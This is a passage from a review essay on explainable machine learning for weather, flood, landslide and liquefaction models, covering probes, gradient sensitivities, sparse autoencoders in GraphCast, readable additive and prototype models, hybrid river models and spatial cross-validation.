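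Lees and colleagues used a probe, which is a small model that tries to read a chosen quantity from a network's internal numbers. The researchers first freeze the trained network, run it through years of weather and save the cell state for every day. They then take a separate record of snow and fit a linear regression to it:

snow(t) ≈ w₁c₁(t) + w₂c₂(t) + … + wₙcₙ(t) + b

Here c₁ to cₙ are the numbers in the cell state on day t, and w₁ to wₙ and b are the probe's weights. Fitting the probe doesn't change the network. If the probe estimates snow well for data it was not fitted to, the cell state contains information about snow that a weighted sum can extract. Researchers keep the probe simple because a large network used as a probe could work out the snow depth from almost any record of past weather, so its success would reveal little about the river model.

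The result makes hydrological sense, because spring flow depends on winter snow. However, a successful probe leaves several other possibilities open.

The probe may be detecting the season rather than snow depth, since any number that rises each winter and falls each spring will correlate with snow depth. A fairer test is whether the probe can distinguish a snowy January from a dry one.

A probe may also succeed because the information comes from the inputs rather than from training. Snow depends on temperature and precipitation, and an LSTM receives both. Even with random weights, its cell state would retain some information about the past few weeks' weather, and a probe might be able to estimate snow from it to some extent. Fitting the same probe to an untrained network and comparing the results shows how much training contributed.

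The network may also contain the information without using it. Suppose one number in the cell state follows the snow perfectly but has a weight of zero in the output. The probe would succeed, but removing that number would not change the predicted flow. To test whether the network uses the information, a researcher has to intervene, for example by removing the snow signal from the cell state in March. If the network uses that signal to track stored snow, the predicted spring flow should fall. If nothing changes, either the network does not use the signal or the same information is stored elsewhere.

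### Sorting Europe's floods by cause

Jiang, Bevacqua and Zscheischler (2022), in *River flooding mechanisms and their changes in Europe revealed by explainable machine learning*, used explanations to study floods rather than to check a model. They trained LSTMs to predict river flow from weather in catchments across Europe. For the highest flow of each year, they calculated how much the weather on each preceding day contributed to the prediction, and grouped floods whose contributions followed similar patterns over time.

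The floods fell into three groups. In one, most of the contribution to the model's prediction came from rain in the few days before. In another, it came from rain over a longer period, which leaves the soil too wet to absorb more. The third group matched melting snow. Over the decades, snowmelt floods had become less common and floods from recent rain more common.

Hydrologists already knew all three mechanisms, and the researchers named the groups after the mechanisms they recognised. The groups are therefore a good sign that the networks learned something sensible, but they are not a discovery. The trend is a better candidate for one, because anyone can check its consequences without the networks. If snowmelt is causing fewer floods than before, the affected catchments should have fewer floods in the melt season, and snow stations should record less snow beforehand.

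### Disturbing an AI weather model

An AI weather model has far more internal numbers than a river model, but researchers can test it as they would test a physics-based one, by disturbing the atmosphere and watching what happens. Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, did this with Pangu-Weather, a model published the same year. They started from an average winter or summer atmosphere. Such a state never occurs in reality, and the model would normally begin to change it at once, so at each step they subtracted the change that the model makes to the undisturbed average:

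x(next) = N(x) − [N(x̄) − x̄] + f

N is the model, x is the current state, x̄ is the average state, and f is a steady disturbance that the researchers add, such as extra heat. Without f, the atmosphere stays exactly as it is, so any change is a response to f.

In one experiment with Pangu-Weather, researchers created a region of low pressure about 5 km above the North Pacific, with no wind around it. In the real atmosphere, air would start to flow into the low, and the Earth's rotation would gradually turn it until it circled the low. In the model, the wind blew inward at about 5 m/s after one hour. After three hours it had reached about 10 m/s and turned clockwise, and after six hours it blew almost parallel to the lines of equal height. When the researchers put the low on the equator, where the turning effect of the rotation vanishes, the wind turned more slowly.

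The other experiments also gave realistic results:

| Disturbance | Response |
|---|---|
| Weak steady heating of the tropics (0.1°C per day) | Waves spread into the middle latitudes of both hemispheres, stronger in the winter one |
| A trough over the western North Pacific in winter | Storms with fronts develop and spread eastward; in summer they are much weaker |
| A weak low over the tropical Atlantic in late summer | It becomes a hurricane if it starts more than about 5 hPa deep, and does not intensify otherwise |
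| A strong low with all water vapour removed | It quickly decays |

Hakim and Masanam had expected the model to fail by letting a local disturbance affect the whole globe at once, since nothing in its training prevents this. The starting states were unlike anything in the training data, so the model can't have just recalled a similar day. But the agreement is mostly qualitative. The researchers chose the experiments subjectively and did not run the same ones in a physics-based model. They also found a clear artefact in which the simulated atmosphere jumped whenever the forecast switched between Pangu-Weather's four networks, which have time steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours.

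Studies of individual storms have since found errors in the details. *AI weather models show promise for hurricane forecasts*, a Rice University article about a 2026 study, describes two AI models whose hurricanes often looked convincing. But near the storm centres, the winds departed notably from gradient wind balance, the relationship between wind and pressure that holds in a mature cyclone. Both models also tended to make the inner core too large.

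*Evaluating the skill of AI and physics-based models* compared forecasts of storms that hit the UK in February 2020. The AI models GraphCast and Pangu-Weather predicted surface winds as well as or better than the average of ECMWF's physics-based forecasts, but their errors in physically linked variables were less correlated than those of the physics-based forecasts. If a physics-based model makes a storm too shallow, we expect its winds to be too weak as well, because its equations link storm depth and wind speed. The AI models seem to have learned a weaker link between them.

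### Where should we change the atmosphere to change the storm?

Gradients allow a more detailed test, because they show how a forecast would respond to a small change at any point in the input. In *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?*, Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues (2025) examined cyclone Xynthia, which killed more than 50 people in Europe in February 2010. They calculated how the predicted kinetic energy of the wind over the Bay of Biscay depended on the state of the atmosphere 36 hours earlier, and compared the result with a previous study that used the adjoint of a physics-based model.

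The two sets of maps were very similar. Both showed that the wind depended most on a filament of moist air, about 40 km wide, in the band of vapour running from the Azores towards Portugal. For the north–south wind, both had the same S-shaped pattern west of Portugal. Changing the starting state in the direction the gradients indicated strengthened the storm, and the opposite change weakened it by a similar amount.

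The comparison could only be qualitative, because the two models had different variables, resolutions and starting data. Xynthia was also in the AI model's training data. Baño-Medina and colleagues argue that this hardly matters, because the storm made up only 0.01% of the samples, and add that an unphysical pattern would have suggested overfitting. They did find one such pattern, in which the wind near the surface also appeared to depend on conditions high in the atmosphere, and they know of no physical reason for it. They treat this as a possible spurious correlation that developers should fix.

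Other AI models have done worse. Higgs and colleagues describe work by Tian and colleagues (2026), who compared the sensitivities of GraphCast with those of a physics-based weather model. GraphCast's forecasts depended too much on conditions at the location the researchers disturbed and lacked the expected dependence on conditions upstream. Its sensitivities to moisture were about ten times too large. NeuralGCM, which combines physical equations with learned components, had noisy sensitivities that varied erratically with height.

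These comparisons leave some doubt about whether a mismatch comes from the AI model or from differences between the two systems. Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models*, removed this doubt by using a simpler system, a two-dimensional simulation of a fluid in which warm plumes rise and cool fluid sinks. They trained four networks on the simulation's output and obtained the correct sensitivities from its adjoint. They then asked how the temperature of one region depended on the state 20 steps earlier.

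| Network | Rank by forecast accuracy | Error in sensitivity | Similarity of pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFactFormer-RB | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Swin Transformer | 2 | About 2 | 0.3 |
| AFNO | 3 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| FNO | 4 | About 2 | 0.3 |

All four models forecast well, with average errors below about 12% even after 100 steps. But three of them had sensitivity errors above 1, the error we would get by assuming that the starting state had no effect. The Swin Transformer made the second-best forecasts, but its sensitivities matched the physics no better than those of the least accurate model. The correct sensitivity map had one continuous band, mostly of a single sign, while the Swin Transformer's map had patches of opposite signs in its place.

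Chen and colleagues also checked whether the gradients described the networks faithfully by making small changes to the starting state and running each network again. Each network responded much as its gradients predicted, so the explanations were accurate even for the three networks that misrepresented the fluid. Higgs and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with the three Lorenz equations, but Chen and colleagues studied a system with whole fields of temperature and velocity, and found differences between networks trained on the same data.

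The correct sensitivities are unknown for real weather and climate, so Chen and colleagues propose three indirect tests, which they apply to a network that forecasts El Niño up to 20 months ahead. The sensitivities should be similar across many El Niño events, match the network's response when the inputs really change, and agree with established precursors of El Niño. The network did reasonably well on all three. However, a network that had consistently learned the wrong thing could also pass the first two, as the Swin Transformer's faithful gradients show. Only the third test compares the network with the climate, and it can only confirm what oceanographers already believe.

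### Hurricanes inside GraphCast

Gradients connect inputs to outputs without showing what happens in between. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (MacMillan and Ouellette, 2025) uses a method from language model research to examine the inside of GraphCast. GraphCast represents the atmosphere with 512 numbers at each of 40,962 points around the globe and updates them in 16 layers. Each number usually varies with many unrelated things, so probing them one by one reveals little.

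A sparse autoencoder rewrites them in a more readable form. It learns a dictionary of patterns, here 4,096 of them, and describes the 512 numbers at each point as a weighted sum of a few:

v ≈ α₁w₁ + α₂w₂ + … + b, with at most 32 of the α's above zero

Here v is the list of 512 numbers, each w is a pattern in the dictionary, and each α is the strength of that pattern at that point. Researchers call these patterns "features", but they are not input variables. No one specifies the patterns in advance. The autoencoder learns only to reproduce v accurately with few patterns, and the researchers then map where each pattern is active.

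Some patterns followed tropical cyclones, others bands of heavy rain, and two followed the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, which is neither an input nor an output of GraphCast. MacMillan and Ouellette point out that the sea-ice result is only a correlation, and the doubts about snow in a river model apply here too, because many things in the polar regions follow the seasons. Other patterns were unrelated to weather and followed the grid on which GraphCast does its calculations.

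MacMillan and Ouellette also ran the autoencoder on a copy of GraphCast with random weights. The patterns it found there showed daily and yearly cycles too, so those cycles come at least partly from the data rather than from what GraphCast learned. But the strongest patterns in the untrained copy mostly marked fixed regions of the globe, while many of the strongest in the trained model resembled weather.

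For cyclones, they used a probe to predict from a single pattern whether a point lay inside a storm. They scored the probe by F1, which has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of flagged points that lie in a storm with the share of storm points that the probe flags. The best pattern scored 0.48, and the best of the original 512 numbers scored 0.01.

The researchers then tested whether GraphCast uses this pattern. In a ten-day forecast of Hurricane Ida (2021), they strengthened or weakened the pattern by 5%, 10% or 50% at every step and changed nothing else. The hurricane grew stronger or weaker with the pattern. The largest increase produced a physically impossible runaway storm. With the other changes, Ida followed roughly the same path and weakened over land, and with moderate changes, wind and pressure stayed in balance around the eye.

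This is much better evidence than a probe because it shows that the forecast depends on the pattern, but it doesn't establish what the pattern represents. MacMillan and Ouellette note that a pattern that seems to detect hurricanes could merely respond to strongly rotating air, and that the balance between wind and pressure might reflect GraphCast's ability to repair itself after a disturbance.

The AI weather model GraphCast may not represent tropical cyclones with a single pattern. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, trained five autoencoders on the same layer of GraphCast from different random starts and compared them on 205 cyclones. The pattern that best matched the storms' positions scored between 0.35 and 0.51. It led the next best pattern by 0.31 in one autoencoder but by only 0.03 in another. In all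 five, several patterns shared the information about position, and some of them also followed the shape of the pressure field.

Liu and colleagues also found that, in the first seven layers, the leading pattern matched the storm's present position at least as well as its position six hours later. From the eighth layer on, it matched the later position better. GraphCast predicts the weather six hours ahead, so we would expect this if it moves the storm forward as it calculates. The researchers stress that they measured whether the patterns correspond to the storm's position, not whether GraphCast uses them. Showing that it relies on them would take interventions like the one on Ida.

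The autoencoder may also misrepresent what the model has learned. *Beyond Linear Superposition* (2026) argues that the standard type can merge several physical mechanisms into one pattern, and proposes a more flexible version. *Mechanistic Interpretability Tool for AI Weather Models* (2026) notes that researchers have not yet applied this kind of analysis extensively to AI weather models, and most results so far concern GraphCast.

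### Discovery or recognition?

Huang and colleagues argue that explanations can reveal knowledge in models that scientists would otherwise overlook. They imagine using physics-based models for what is already known and AI to explore the rest, with explanations connecting the two. MacMillan and Ouellette similarly hope that the internal patterns of weather models will lead scientists to new physical pathways. This is plausible, because a network that predicts something better than any existing theory must have captured something the theory lacks.

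One objection is that scientists accept the patterns they expected. Hydrologists looked for signs of snow and found them, and Jiang and colleagues recognised three textbook causes of floods. For Xynthia, the researchers counted the moist filament as learned physics and the upper-level signal as a probable error. They may well be right about both, but if researchers always treat familiar patterns as evidence for the model and unfamiliar ones as noise, they can't learn anything new from explanations. Loose standards of evidence make this problem worse. In a survey of explanation research that Huang and colleagues cite in a later version of their review, 33% of technical evaluations relied on anecdotal evidence.

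The objection applies to some of these studies more than others. Hakim and Masanam stated their expectations beforehand, and the model's results contradicted them. Chen and colleagues had the correct answer in advance from the adjoint, and three of the four networks failed to match it. A familiar pattern is good evidence when the test could easily have come out differently, but poor evidence when the researcher chose the method, baseline and example after seeing the maps.

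So far, explanations have been much better at showing that a model has recovered a known process than at finding a new one. One candidate for a new finding comes from Hunt and Turner (2024), who explained a boosted-tree model of the low-pressure systems that bring monsoon rain to South Asia. Higgs and colleagues credit this work with new insight into how those systems intensify. They also report that Vonich and Hakim (2026) used GraphCast's gradients to find systematic corrections to the standard record of past weather, and that the corrections cut errors in ten-day forecasts by 86%. The corrections may reveal real biases in that record, but they may also just compensate for GraphCast's own faults, since the gradients point towards whatever improves its forecast.

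Evidence from outside the network can help answer such questions. If the corrections are real, they should bring the record closer to observations not used to make it and improve the forecasts of a physics-based model. If the upper-level signal for Xynthia is real, changing the upper atmosphere in a physics-based model should change the wind over the Bay of Biscay. Neither test would be conclusive if the physics-based model had the same gap as the theory, but a positive result would still be strong evidence.

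Before that, researchers can rule out some false patterns with less effort. If a simpler model is just as accurate, as in the aftershock case, the network's complexity adds no evidence that it has learned a real process. A pattern that also appears when the inputs are paintings, or when the network's weights are random, does not come from learned physics. A pattern that disappears when researchers retrain the network from a different random start is probably an accident of training.

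Researchers then need to test a prediction that distinguishes the pattern from other explanations. For aftershocks, the main alternative to shear stress is distance from the fault. Seismologists could compare areas of rock that are equally far from a fault but were sheared by different amounts in the earthquake. If the more heavily sheared rock has more aftershocks, stress matters apart from distance. If the numbers are equal, the network had learned only how far away the fault was.

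## Would a model that can be read directly predict as well?

In the aftershock dispute, a formula with two parameters predicted as well as a deep network with 13,451, and people can read the formula directly. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that simple models can match complex ones on many problems, and that high-stakes decisions should therefore rely on models people can read rather than on black boxes with explanations attached.

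### The case against explained black boxes

If an explanation matched a black-box model perfectly, we could use the explanation in place of the model. Any explanation simpler than its model must therefore be wrong in some cases. Rudin points out that an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and the user can't tell which cases those are.

Even an explanation that reproduces every prediction may use different features from the model it explains. US courts use a commercial score called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists approximated it with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS was racially biased. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in these data, so COMPAS could produce the same pattern without using race. Heatmaps leave out even more, because they show which parts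 of an image a network used but not how it used them. In Rudin's example, heatmaps of the evidence that a photograph shows a husky and that it shows a flute look almost the same.

A readable model also makes it easier to add information it lacks. Suppose an emergency manager learns that a levee is leaking. If the flood model is a black box, the manager can't tell whether it already accounts for weak levees, or how much to raise the predicted probability of flooding.

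Rudin's one example from environmental hazards is less convincing. During the 2018 California wildfires, Google displayed estimates from the company BreezoMeter that the air was ideal for outdoor activities, while other models showed dangerous pollution and people found ash on their cars. Nobody outside the company could find out why, because the model was secret. It may or may not also have been too complicated to follow, so the case is better evidence for publishing models than for simplifying them.

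Although many researchers assume otherwise, Rudin argues that a readable model need not be less accurate than a black box, particularly for structured data with meaningful features, such as slope and rainfall. Three rules based on age, sex and past offences predict arrests about as well as the black-box model COMPAS, which uses more than 130 inputs. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed data set. Reading the models exposed mistakes in the data, and correcting them improved predictions much more than changing the algorithm did.

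There is also a theoretical argument that a simple model can predict as well as a complex one. When data are limited, many different models may be about equally accurate. Rudin calls these models the Rashomon set, and expects a large set to contain at least one simple model. This is plausible but not guaranteed, and the simple model may be hard to find. As with retrained networks, equally accurate models may also rely on different features, so reading one of them won't show which feature drives the hazard.

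Rudin suggests that regulators could ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever a readable model performs as well. A weaker rule would only require developers to report how accurate the readable alternatives are.

The usual reply is that images and long sequences need deep networks. Rudin accepts that these networks have a large advantage on images, but thinks designers can build some readable steps into them without losing accuracy. Rudin also concedes that readable models often take more computing, time and expertise to build. A readable model can still be wrong. For example, a small decision tree that predicts landslides near roads is easy to follow, but it may only reflect where surveyors looked.

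Youssef, Shao and colleagues (2022) note in *Landslide Susceptibility Modeling by Interpretable Neural Network* that a decision tree is explainable in theory but often hard to interpret once it has many features or branches.

### Adding up curves

Additive models cope better with more features, because each feature gets its own curve. For a yes-or-no outcome, the model is

log-odds = β₀ + Σ f_i(x_i) + Σ f_ij(x_i, x_j)

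Each f_i is a curve for one feature, each f_ij is a table for one pair of features, and β₀ is a constant. The probability is 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds)). Suppose a debris-flow model starts with a constant of −1.4, then adds 1.2 for tonight's rain, 0.5 for the steep, burned ground and 0.3 for their combination. The log-odds are then 0.6, which gives a probability of 65%. These contributions resemble SHAP values, which a separate method has to estimate. Because the model makes its prediction by adding these contributions, their fidelity is not in doubt.

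The explainable boosting machine (EBM) builds its curves from very small decision trees. *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje, 2026) describes the training. The model starts by giving every record the same log-odds, based on the overall share of positive cases. The algorithm then fits a tree with at most three final groups to the errors, using only the first feature, and adds 1% of the tree's output to the model. It does the same with each remaining feature in turn, and repeats the cycle for up to 5,000 rounds. Because each tree uses only one feature, all the trees for rainfall, for example, add up to a single rainfall curve. Finally, the algorithm finds the pairs of features that best explain the remaining errors and fits a table for each pair. XGBoost also adds up small corrections, but its trees mix features,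 so they can't be separated into one curve per feature.

Youssef and colleagues make their curves from small neural networks instead. Each curve is a sum of bell shapes:

f(x) = Σ_k w_k exp(−(a_k x + b_k)²) + c

To capture combinations of features, the researchers multiply the features and give each product its own curve. For example, a 20° slope with 3,000 mm of rain a year and a 30° slope with 2,000 mm have the same product, so they get the same score from this curve. Fifteen features form 105 pairs and 455 triples, and the algorithm keeps only the products that improve the predictions. They first train a deep "teacher" network and then train the additive network to imitate it.

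The test covered 2,289 landslides in three regions of the easternmost Himalaya. The average AUC was 0.856 with single features and 0.890 with products of two features, and the higher score was over 98% of the teacher model's performance. Logistic regression scored 0.848 and a physical model of slope stability 0.727. Using a separate curve for each feature was hardly better than logistic regression, and most of the improvement over it came from the products.

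The most important products combined slope with a measure of rainfall. Their curves rose steeply and then levelled off, which makes physical sense, because extra rain does little once the soil is saturated. Although the curves are easy to read, they show only patterns in the landslide inventory, so the paper goes too far when it calls its ranking of the features causal.

### Editing a model by hand

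Strong shaking can make wet, loose soil behave like a liquid, and the ground near a river may then slide towards the bank, which is called lateral spreading. Hsiao and colleagues trained an EBM on 7,291 sites from the 2011 earthquake in Christchurch, New Zealand. The ground had spread by at least 0.3 m at 3,055 of them. The features were groundwater depth, peak ground acceleration (the strength of the shaking), elevation, slope and distance to the nearest river. The model had five curves and ten pair tables.

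The model learned to lower the predicted risk where groundwater was less than 0.7 m deep or acceleration was above 0.51 g, about half the acceleration of gravity. Engineers expect more spreading, not less, where groundwater is shallow and shaking is strong. Where acceleration was above 0.51 g and groundwater was less than 1.2 m deep, the pair table lowered the log-odds by a further 0.7.

These patterns come from few sites. Only 21 training sites had groundwater less than 0.7 m deep, and the ground spread at two of them. It spread at another two of the 35 sites with both strong shaking and shallow water. Hsiao and colleagues suspect that a factor missing from the model, such as soil type, protected the rest.

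They corrected the model's curves first, then its tables. For groundwater and shaking, they fitted a smooth S-shaped curve to the parts of each original curve that agreed with soil mechanics, then replaced the whole original with it. For distance to the river, they drew a step by hand, because a riverbank either gives the ground somewhere to slide or doesn't. They then added the new curves together in pairs to make new tables, rescaled these to the range of the original tables, and replaced only the original cells that differed from the new ones by more than 40% of that range. In the table for groundwater and shaking, this changed about 12% of the 900 cells.

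The edits lowered test accuracy from 79.9% to 75.0%. They corrected 56 wrong predictions but made 109 correct ones wrong, and 78 of the new errors were false alarms. A random forest scored 82% and XGBoost 84%, while always predicting "no spreading" would have been right about 58% of the time.

One of those false alarms was Site 2639, which is 90 m from a river and shook at 0.52 g but did not spread. The original model predicted this correctly, mainly because its table for distance and shaking contributed −3.7. The edited table contributed +3.2, which made the prediction wrong. Hsiao and colleagues still prefer the edited model here because they consider the original to have been right for the wrong physical reason.

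They have a good point, since no engineer believes that stronger shaking makes ground safer. But the data probably reflected something real. About 42% of all the sites spread. If the 21 sites with the shallowest groundwater were independent and had the same chance of spreading, two or fewer would spread only about once in 700 times. Neighbouring sites are not independent, because they often share the same soil, and that fits the suspicion that soil was the missing factor. The strange curve was wrong about groundwater, but it was also a clue that the model needed another input. Editing the curve removed that clue along with the error, and the model still has no information about soil. Adding soil type and retraining would be a better remedy, if the data exist.

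Whether the edits did more good than harm depends on how the two models perform elsewhere. The test sites came from the same earthquake as the training sites, so a model could score well by relying on any local coincidence between shallow groundwater and firm soil. That coincidence might not hold in another city, and the edited model could do better there. A test on a second earthquake would show whether it does, but so far the only measured effect of the edits is a loss of five percentage points.

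Some of that loss may come from the method. The researchers changed some curves after training without refitting the rest, which may still be compensating for the original versions of the edited curves. Requiring risk to rise with shaking from the start of training might lead to a smaller loss. Expert review can only correct the parts of a model that experts already have expectations about. The researchers had no clear physical expectation for elevation, so they left the table for elevation and shaking unchanged, even though it had the largest average effect in the original model.

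The study also complicates the choice between readable models and post-hoc explanations. SHAP plots of the random forest and XGBoost showed the same odd effect of strong shaking, so a post-hoc explanation was enough to find the fault. The EBM added a way to change that effect. Because shaking appears in one curve and four tables, the researchers also applied SHAP to the EBM to see shaking's total effect.

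### Comparing new maps with old ones

A network that takes in weather maps has thousands of inputs, far too many to give each its own curve. Prototype networks compare parts of a new map with parts of past ones, much as a forecaster might recall a similar day. *This Looks Like That There* (Barnes, Barnes and colleagues, 2022) adapted this idea from a network that identified birds in photographs.

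Convolutional layers first turn each patch of the map into a list of numbers. The network then compares this list with each of its stored examples, called prototypes:

similarity = log[(d² + 1) / (d² + ε)]

Here d is the distance between the two lists and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The similarity is large when the lists nearly match and approaches zero as they move apart. The network multiplies the similarity by a learned weight for the location, because warm water indicates El Niño only in the right part of the Pacific. It keeps the best match for each prototype and adds the weighted scores into a total for each possible answer. During training, the algorithm regularly replaces each prototype with the closest patch from a training map, so a scientist can look up the date it came from.

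Narayanan and Bergen (2026), in *Prototype-based Explainable Neural Networks with Channel-specific Reasoning for Geospatial Learning Tasks*, gave each weather variable its own prototypes. Their network identified the phase of the Madden–Julian oscillation, a region of tropical storms that moves east from the Indian Ocean to the Pacific. For one day in phase 3, the main evidence was a match with the clouds over the Indian Ocean on 30 March 2014, followed by a match with high-level winds over the Pacific on a different day. The network was right 55.3% of the time, against 52.5% for a standard network with the same convolutional layers. The test covered only three years, so the small difference may be due to chance. On satellite images of land use, the prototype network was slightly less accurate than the standard one, at 92.6% against 94.5%.

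The points accurately show how the network reaches its answer, but only from the similarity scores onward. Ordinary convolutional layers produce the lists of numbers, so a user can't check why the network treats two patches as similar. In a test with handwritten digits, the network was right 97.8% of the time, even though the prototype that was most often the largest contributor to the answer "8" was a picture of a 2.

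### Learned parts inside a river model

Hydrologists had readable river models long before LSTMs. A conceptual model treats a catchment as one or more stores of water, such as soil and groundwater. With a single store S, the simplest version is

dS/dt = P − E − Q, with Q = S/k

P is precipitation, E is evaporation, Q is the flow in the river, and k sets how slowly the store drains. These models are generally still less accurate than LSTMs, according to *Towards CONUS-Wide ML-Augmented Conceptually-Interpretable Modeling of Catchment-Scale Precipitation-Storage-Runoff Dynamics* (2025).

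A hybrid model keeps the stores but uses a neural network to set parameters such as k. *Differentiable, learnable, regionalized process-based models with physical outputs can approach state-of-the-art hydrologic prediction accuracy* (2022) reported that hybrids came close to the LSTM's accuracy. The hybrids also output soil moisture and groundwater storage, which an agency can use to tell the public why a river is rising.

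However, the network may not leave the physical part intact. Álvarez Chaves, Acuña Espinoza and colleagues (2026), in *When physics gets in the way*, let an LSTM reset the parameters of three physical models every day, in 671 British river basins. One was a conventional model and one had a single store, or bucket. The third was deliberate nonsense, in which rain first enters the slowest, deepest store and then moves up through the soil. The scores are median Nash–Sutcliffe efficiencies (NSE), where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the river's average flow:

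| Physical model | Alone | With an LSTM setting its parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 0.747 | 0.839 |
| Single bucket | 0.582 | 0.852 |
| Nonsense | 0.511 | 0.801 |

An LSTM with no physical model scored 0.865, higher than any of the hybrids. The nonsense hybrid outperformed the conventional model used alone. In one basin, the hybrid's LSTM had adjusted the parameters so that water effectively bypassed some of the stores, so the nonsense model behaved much like a single bucket with a delay. Anyone who relied on the model's diagram would have misunderstood how it worked, because its "groundwater" did not represent groundwater.

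Álvarez Chaves and colleagues also propose a way to detect this. They generated river flows from a known equation and fitted several hybrids, all of which predicted the flows almost perfectly. When the physical part had the right equation, the LSTM kept the parameters nearly constant and found their true values. When the equation was wrong, the LSTM varied the parameters strongly to compensate. A hydrologist can therefore plot the parameters over time, and if k changes with every storm, the network is probably compensating for an error in the physical model.

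*On strictly enforced mass conservation constraints for modeling the rainfall-runoff process* finds that requiring a model to account for all the water appears to reduce its accuracy. One proposed reason is errors in the data. If rain gauges miss a tenth of the rain, a model that can't add water will have trouble matching the river's measured flow.

### Six concepts for a flood

Forecasters often describe a flood by its cause, such as snowmelt or heavy rain on wet soil. Levinkopf, Morin and Goldman (2026), in *Context-Aware Concept Distillation for Trustworthy Flood Prediction*, tried to express an LSTM's predictions in similar terms. Their LSTM predicts river flow from a year of daily values for 14 weather and soil variables, plus 51 fixed properties of each basin. The data cover 5,203 basins around the world. The researchers used 2001–2014 for training and 2018–2020 for testing, and studied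 only the 10% of days with the highest flow.

They computed SHAP values for these days and summarised them over seven separate periods, from the most recent three days back to the period six to twelve months earlier. For each period, they recorded how much each variable contributed, when, and whether its influence was spread out or came in a single burst. They then grouped days with similar patterns, which produced six groups with provisional names such as "delayed snowmelt", "wet-soil storms" and "convective flash flood".

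A small network, the encoder, learns to read the LSTM's 256 internal numbers and give a probability p for each concept. A second part turns the six probabilities into a flow:

flow = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₆p₆ + b

The weights differ between basins because the same storm produces more runoff on steep rock than on flat sand. Another small network sets the weights from each basin's fixed properties.

The formula reproduced the LSTM's predictions with a median NSE of 0.70, but only 0.25 when it used the same weights for every basin. An ordinary neural network given the same concept probabilities and basin properties scored 0.60. This network, not the LSTM, is the black box that Levinkopf and colleagues say their readable model outperformed. All three scores measure agreement with the LSTM, whose own median NSE against real river measurements was about 0.60, so they don't measure how well the six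 concepts predict floods.

This method is closer to the explained black boxes that Rudin criticises than to a replacement for them, because it still needs the LSTM and only the last step is simple enough to read. It also inherits any faults in the SHAP values that define the concepts. A hydrologist on the team checked the concept names against samples of the data, but the researchers have not yet tested the concepts with the people who would use them. They warn that the method could give a plausible explanation for a systematic error in the LSTM, which they call "interpretable misinformation", and recommend showing the model's past errors next to its explanations.

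### How large is the gap?

| Problem | Measure | Readable or partly readable | Black box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lateral spreading | Accuracy | EBM 79.9%, edited EBM 75.0% | Random forest 82%, XGBoost 84% |
| Himalayan landslides | AUC | Additive network 0.890 | Deep network, at most about 0.91 |
| Madden–Julian phase | Accuracy | Prototype network 55.3% | Standard network 52.5% |
| Land use | Accuracy | Prototype network 92.6% | Standard network 94.5% |
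| British rivers | Median NSE | Conventional model 0.747, best hybrid 0.852 | LSTM 0.865 |

When the inputs were a short list of meaningful features, the unedited readable models came within about four percentage points of the best black box, or within 2% for landslides. This mostly supports Rudin's claim that readable models can predict as well, which she makes most firmly for this kind of data. For rivers, the fully readable model trails the LSTM by much more. Prototype networks and hybrids come close to the black boxes by keeping a neural network inside, so people can read only part of them.

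In Christchurch, even a small gap in accuracy meant that the unedited EBM made about 45 more errors than XGBoost across roughly 1,100 test sites. A council might accept the extra errors in a hazard map it has to defend to homeowners, particularly if engineers can find and question the EBM's doubtful curves. A flood-warning service would find it harder to give up the accuracy of an LSTM.

Rudin's weaker rule suits this situation better than a ban, because it lets each agency see how much accuracy it would lose by using a readable model for its own hazard.

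## Can testing justify trust in a model nobody can read?

If a flood-warning service keeps its LSTM because no readable model predicts as well, the obvious reason to trust it is its record. Most sailors trust satellite navigation receivers for the same reason. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London notes that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and argues that proven accuracy can matter more than explanation in medical AI too. Durán and Formanek make a similar argument about computer simulations in *Grounds for Trust* (2018). They argue that a person can be justified in believing the output of a process too complex to follow if the process is reliable, and that tests against data and a history of successful use are evidence of reliability.

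The main objection is that a track record covers only conditions like those it came from. Decades of aspirin use in adults did not reveal that the drug can bring on Reye's syndrome, a rare and dangerous illness, in children with flu or chickenpox. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) applies this objection to AI weather models. It argues that physical laws still hold in unprecedented weather, whereas a purely learned model essentially interpolates between past patterns, so such a model needs more testing before anyone relies on it alone for warnings. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that such a model can predict extremes beyond its training data.

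This objection is about whether the tests resemble the conditions in which people will use the model, and in hazard science they often don't. Opacity isn't really the issue, since a small decision tree can fail just as badly as a black-box model in a new region.

### Neighbours in the test set

The standard test is random cross-validation. Researchers divide the records at random into, say, ten parts, train the model on nine, test it on the tenth, and repeat until every part has been used for testing. This works well if the records are independent, but neighbouring places resemble each other, so a model can score well on a test hillside by repeating the answer for a nearby one in its training data.

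Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020), in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, measured how much this matters for maps of forest biomass, the mass of living trees per hectare. They combined inventories of 11.8 million trees in five central African countries into about 60,000 pixels of one square kilometre. A random forest predicted each pixel's biomass from 36 satellite, climate and terrain variables. In random cross-validation, it explained 53% of the variance, with a typical error of 19%.

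The researchers then grouped the pixels into 44 geographical clusters and tested the random forest on each cluster after training it on the others. It explained only 14% of the variance, and the typical error rose to 26%. Predicting the average biomass everywhere gave an error of 28%, so the 36 variables improved the predictions very little.

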